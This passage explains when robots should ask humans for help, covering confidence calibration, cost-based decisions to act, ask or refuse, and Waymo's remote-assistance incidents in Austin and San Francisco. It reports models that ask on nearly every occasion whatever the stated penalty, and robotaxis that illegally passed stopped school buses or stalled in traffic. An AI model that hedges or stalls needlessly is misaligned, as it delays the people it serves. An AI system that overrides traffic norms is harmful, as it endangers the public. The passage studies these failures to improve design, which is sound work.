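The two are equal when p is 5/8.5, or about 0.59, and the robot should ask if p is lower. This again applies the value-of-information rule to an unreliable person. The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for asking is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

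The researchers set the penalty for asking a question at 1, 3, 6 and 10, and told the models the penalty each time. On failed grasps, the models were right at most about a third of the time, so most of them should have asked until the penalty reached a little over 5 and then stopped, but none did. Three of the models asked on all or nearly all occasions at every penalty, and Llama asked on only 19 to 29 per cent. Cosmos-Reason2 asked 11 to 89 per cent of the time depending on how the prompt was worded, but the size of the penalty did not affect how often it asked.

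These were fairly small open models, with 35 or 36 test cases for each type of failure. The researchers didn't test frontier models, which may judge themselves better, and no model had to recognise a social setting. The numbers shouldn't be applied to a hospital robot running on Claude Fable 5.2. But shuffling the options and changing the stated costs are easy tests that a buyer could run on any robot.

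Even a confidence score that looks well calibrated may have little to do with the evidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's reasoning and measured how much this changed its confidence in what it had seen. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores barely changed in 64 to 73 per cent of cases, and in 70 to 79 per cent after training meant to improve calibration. Like the robot that is 94 per cent confident at every door, such a model may have learned how often it is right without learning to check what is in front of it.

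### Correcting the numbers

Engineers can often fix overconfidence without retraining the model. One common method, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by a number T before the softmax formula converts them into probabilities. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on past cases. In the earlier chapel example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 gave "waiting room" a probability of 84 per cent. Setting T to 2 lowers this to 63 per cent. The label is still wrong, but the robot is now more likely to ask. Pathak and Krishna used this method on their own image classifier and brought its average confidence to 0.57, close to its accuracy of 0.55.

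*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) describes a system that predicts what someone wants to do next, so that an assistive device can help. Correcting the system's confidence in its predictions reduced miscalibration about tenfold without changing accuracy. The device acts only if the corrected confidence is above a threshold and otherwise holds back.

The correction may not work in a new place. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task. Its expected calibration error was 0.032 on recordings of one type of robot arm, but 0.148 in domains that were new to it, where it often underestimated the probability of success. A delivery robot with the same fault would ask needless questions. A hospital would be wise to check calibration on its own wards instead of relying on the manufacturer's figure.

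*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to recognising a scene. In it, three open models labelled 34,912 frames from robots' cameras as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, based on how close the robot was to people and obstacles. Qwen2.5-VL had the most reliable confidence of the three. But Pathak and Krishna found its internal probabilities almost uninformative, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee one on another.

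Qwen was also the most accurate, with up to 73.37 per cent of frames correct. But 71.6 per cent of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done nearly as well. No model labelled more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames as unsafe in any of the 96 configurations tested. The prompt didn't give the distances that defined each label, so the models may have put some unsafe frames in the middle category. Only 4 per cent of frames were unsafe, so a system can miss almost all of them with little effect on its average scores. Similarly, poor calibration in patients' rooms could have little effect on a robot's overall calibration figures if most of its deliveries go to offices.

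### Combining confidence with costs

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) combines calibrated confidence with a cost table. The system reads a written scene and an instruction, estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and then chooses whether to execute it, ask about it or refuse it by picking the action with the lowest expected cost. The table assigns a cost of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one.

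To estimate the probabilities, the system samples ten answers from a language model and combines the vote with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk. The vote alone can be too crude. With these penalties, if an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when it is more than about 95 per cent sure that it is clear. Suppose all ten answers are "clear", but unanimous votes like this have been right only 90 per cent of the time. The robot would have to ask every time, because no vote can be stronger than ten out of ten. In Derner's tests, a system that used only the vote never carried out a clear instruction with two of the six model configurations.

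With the extra scores, the average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches, including a prompt that stated the penalties. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Derner then froze the system and tested its decisions on written instructions from two new domains, a production cell and a mobile robot. Its average penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher, so its calibration was at least good enough to be useful for instructions from outside the household. The system needs eleven model outputs for each decision instead of one. It also relies on an accurate written description and would fail if the description left out the patient.

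### Measuring accuracy from outside

Pathak and Krishna advise designers to base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's own confidence. Before deployment, an engineer would stage each type of failure, count how often the robot diagnoses it correctly, and compare the result with the threshold. The engineer should repeat the measurement whenever the model, surroundings or costs change.

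A hospital could do the same with doors, by checking how often there is a patient in a room that the robot has labelled "office". On the invented figures for harm, office behaviour is the better choice only if this happens at fewer than 9 per cent of such doors. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding no patients behind n of these doors is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 9 per cent, the hospital would need 32 such doors in a row without a patient. It would need more doors before trusting the label for behaviour that does more harm when the label is wrong. Reading out the name of a drug, which has a switch point of about 0.032, would take 92 doors, while speaking at normal volume would take only 12.

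The sample has to resemble the robot's real deliveries, because the rate depends on how many patients' rooms it visits. One overall rate would also repeat the problem of the 1,000 doors. It would be better to measure accuracy separately for conditions the robot can detect, such as a drawn curtain, a closed door or an unusually dark room. If the label is often wrong when a curtain is drawn, the robot can ask whenever it sees a drawn curtain, however confident it is.

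Conflicting labels within one room could also be a sign that a robot has misread the setting. *Rethinking the semantic classification of indoor places by mobile robots* (2026) describes a classifier that divided a single living room into an office, a storage room and a living room, according to the objects in each part. The researchers kept these conflicting labels on the map, which helped the robot search for objects in unlikely places. A delivery robot that gets "office" when it looks left and "patient's room" when it looks right could treat the conflict as a reason for caution.

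The robot can also check a second source before it asks a person. In the failed-grasp tests, reading the arm's force sensors carried a penalty of 0.5, and this was the best choice for four of the six models once the penalty for asking a question reached 6. For a delivery robot, the equivalent might be checking the room number on a floor plan or the hospital's bed records, either of which could reveal the patient behind the curtain.

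Staged tests cover only the misreadings that someone thought to stage. If the tests didn't include a chapel, the hospital has no measure of how accurately the robot reads chapels, and the robot has to recognise that the place is new. The Pepper robot did so in most of its trials, but there were few of them.

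## Whether human answers are reliable and quick enough

Asking for help doesn't benefit a robot if the answer is wrong or comes too late. The best-documented cases involve Waymo's robotaxis, which can request *remote assistance*, meaning advice from a distant human to a vehicle or robot that keeps control of its own movement. These cases are only an analogy for hospital robots, because the norms are traffic rules and the helper is at a remote screen instead of in the corridor. But a car that is unsure what to do stops, asks someone and acts on the answer, as a delivery robot would if it were unsure whether to go through a door.

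### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

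The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate. Its account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The car was obeying the law until it got the answer, so asking did more harm than staying put would have. Why the agent said "No" is still unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. That is too short to matter when the bus is standing still, but the delay that day could have been much longer.

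Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask a human. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, other drivers breaking the law made the car less certain about a setting it had read correctly. A hospital robot that infers norms from what people do could make a similar mistake on a ward where visitors talk too loudly.

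### The earlier recall

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for passing school buses, but for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo explains that cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. The fault appeared after a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and Waymo installed a fix in November 2025.

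These cars had recognised the bus and given the wrong norm priority, so better remote assistance might not have helped.

The Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, once while a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of these came after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses.

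The regulator is now examining whether Waymo's fix worked. It opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

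The district's request was a way to decide the setting in advance. Similarly, a hospital that learns its robot misbehaves during ward rounds could keep it off the ward at those hours until the supplier shows that the problem is fixed.

### What to ask, and what the helper can see

The prompt in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not determine which. Separate questions would have made the answer easier to check. If the agent had said that the vehicle was not a school bus, the car could have compared that answer with its own view of the stop arms.

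A yes-or-no prompt also pushes an unsure helper to guess, so the prompt should include an "I can't tell" button. The helper should probably get a few seconds of video, since a still picture can catch a flashing light between flashes. The NTSB doesn't say what the agent in Novi saw or which replies were available.

Yes-or-no questions work well when a robot is unsure about one visible fact, but less well for social settings, because the robot may be asking about the wrong thing. If it sends a picture of a desk and asks "Is this an office?", the helper can truthfully say yes while a doctor in the room is telling a man that his wife has died. "Is there any reason not to go in?" would probably get a more useful answer, but it takes longer to answer, and the robot's software has to interpret the reply.

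When a curtain hides a hospital bed from the robot, a remote helper who sees only the robot's camera feed cannot see the bed either. The helper may notice the curtain and realise what it could mean, but has no more evidence than the robot. Access to the hospital's bed records or a way to ring the ward would help.

If a robot sends a remote helper live video of a patient being washed, it has breached the patient's privacy before the helper answers. Blurring the people in the video would reduce the harm, but would also remove some of the cues the helper needs. A nurse on the ward is therefore usually a better person to ask about what is happening in a patient's room.

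### When to question the answer

All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. For example, Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's letter in the same collection describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The senator's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

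They may be true, but checking for obstacles doesn't catch a wrong answer about the setting. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but the answer "No" was about the setting, and the road past the bus may well have been clear. Waymo's recall filing says in the company's defence that the cars' collision avoidance kept working while they drove past buses. A hospital robot could likewise confirm that nobody is in its way and then read out a patient's medication because of a wrong answer.

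The robot has to weigh an answer about the setting against its own earlier estimate before accepting it. The NTSB doesn't report the car's confidence, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the car estimates a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and agents are right 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly say "No" in 45 of them. In the other 100, agents correctly say "No" 95 times. So the signals are active in 45 of the 140 stops where agents say "No", or 32 per cent.

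If passing a loading bus is 50 times as bad as waiting for nothing, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 2 per cent. A second agent who also said "No" would lower that chance to 2.4 per cent, but only if the two judged independently. Two people looking at the same poor picture are likely to make the same mistake. The car might do better to send the evidence back with a message such as "Stop arm detected. Please check again."

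The robot can immediately accept any answer that makes it more careful, because a mistake there usually causes only a delay. It can ask for confirmation when an answer would lift a serious prohibition. A robot that overrules people too readily wastes their time and stays stuck. The law scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that Waymo's cars may have rejected everything their remote helpers recommended during a power cut in San Francisco, though he also offers other explanations.

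Companies can also measure how often their helpers are right. Tesla told the senator in a letter that it audits a random selection of help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if they show a knowledge gap. A hospital could ask its supplier for the error rate from such audits, especially for answers that let the robot do something it would otherwise avoid.

### One power cut, hundreds of requests

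On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a human to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies, which added to the congestion.

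San Francisco held a hearing in March 2026 about the Waymos that stalled during the December power outage. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymos had entered the affected area and that there were 1,593 stoppages. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the hearing summary by SFCTA, the local transportation authority. The city's emergency staff couldn't get through to Waymo, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold to its hotline.

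Remote assistance is affordable because robots usually need it at different times. Suppose 800 robots each have a 1 per cent chance of asking for help in any minute, independently of the others. On average, about eight ask per minute, and more than 20 ask in only about one minute in 10,000. A company whose helpers can answer 20 requests a minute therefore seems well prepared.

That calculation fails when doubt is *correlated*, meaning that one event makes many robots unsure at once. Suppose a power cut raises each robot's chance of asking to 4 per cent a minute. At first 32 robots ask each minute and 20 get an answer. If B robots are waiting, and a waiting robot doesn't ask again, the queue grows each minute by

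$$0.04\,(800 - B) - 20$$

| Minutes into the power cut | Robots waiting | Wait for a robot that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 4.9 minutes |
| 30 | 210 | 10.5 minutes |
| 60 | 273 | 13.6 minutes |

The queue levels off at 300 only because so many robots are waiting that fewer are left to ask. If the power returns after an hour and the robots go back to asking at their usual rate, the helpers need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

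Somewhat fewer requests would have prevented most of this. If each robot's chance of asking rose only to 2.5 per cent, the robots would send 20 requests a minute, and the helpers could just about keep up. A rule that makes a robot slightly too ready to ask may therefore do no visible harm for months and then bring the whole fleet to a halt.

Hospital robots could have the same problem. Emergency lighting changes how every room looks to a camera, and a faulty software update can make every robot unsure on the same morning. If one supplier's helpers serve 20 hospitals, robots in one hospital may wait for help because of trouble in another.

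### More than a shortage of helpers

Waymo's own figures suggest that a shortage of agents can't be the whole explanation. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles. If the cars crossed those 7,000 dark signals at an even rate between noon and 11 p.m., they made about 11 crossings a minute. Even if they had asked for help at every one, 70 agents could have kept up as long as each request took less than about six minutes, and a reply normally takes seconds.

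This calculation is rough because requests peaked in the evening, cars stuck in traffic may have sent requests for other reasons, and not every agent could have helped, since Waymo certifies agents only for particular kinds of request. Still, it fits Smith's suggestion that companies handle excess requests badly, which can cause longer delays than the shortage itself. Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

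Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a boxed-in car achieves nothing until the car in front moves, so helpers who take requests in order of arrival waste some of their effort. Waymo told the hearing that it had since set up a form of triage. In a hospital, a robot blocking the door of a resuscitation room should get help before one carrying a vitamin tablet.

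None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey's office how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders can't work out how close each company is to being overwhelmed. A hospital has more bargaining power as a customer, and can ask for the number of requests in the busiest hour and the longest wait as well as the average.

### One answer for every robot

When many robots face the same uncertainty, one answer can be sent to all of them. Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power outage, so that cars don't need to request human help at dark signals. The company says this lets them cross "more decisively". The change is sensible, because humans would otherwise have to give the same answer thousands of times.

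When many robots share one answer, they also share its errors. If 1,000 robots get separate answers that are each right 95 per cent of the time, about 50 of them will act wrongly, in different places. If all 1,000 follow one instruction that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, usually none will act wrongly, but one time in 20 all of them will. The average number of errors is the same in both cases. A company can check a single instruction much more carefully, which should make it more reliable, but it also needs a quick way to withdraw it.

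An instruction that is right for the city as a whole can also be wrong at a particular junction. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some of the dark intersections, where a car should follow the officer instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop. A car that no longer requests human guidance has to detect the officer by itself. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Rivers doesn't link these failures to the outage update, but police hand signals are the kind of local exception that a fleet-wide instruction can't cover.

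A hospital could send every robot a message that the east wing is on emergency lighting and that room numbers are more reliable than camera labels. But that message wouldn't cover a patient whom nurses have moved into an office because of the power cut. The robots should therefore use it only to settle their shared doubt about the labels, and should still ask when something else looks wrong.

Running fewer robots also shortens the queue for human help. Waymo said it had reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026 (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A smaller fleet limits how many robots can be stuck at once, but doesn't help those that do get stuck.

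### What the robot does while it waits

A slow answer does much less harm if the robot is waiting in a good place. Interiano says that if nobody responds, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In San Francisco, some Waymos stayed where they were at intersections. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as fully self-driving.

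Waymo's letter adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies, but each abandoned request may still take up some of a helper's time. When requests surge, a robot could look for a few more seconds before asking, and it should cancel its request as soon as it no longer needs the answer.

A delivery robot can also ask before it arrives. If an answer usually takes 20 seconds and the robot travels at half a metre per second, it should ask ten metres before the door. It can't see into the room from there, so this works only for questions that staff or hospital records can answer. If no answer has come when it arrives, it should wait against the wall, not in the doorway, and call a nurse to collect the packet if the delivery is urgent.

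People also need to be able to move a robot that is stuck. San Francisco's emergency crews had to clear stalled driverless cars themselves while callers to the company's hotline waited on hold. Any nurse should be able to roll a delivery robot aside without training, a password or a phone call.
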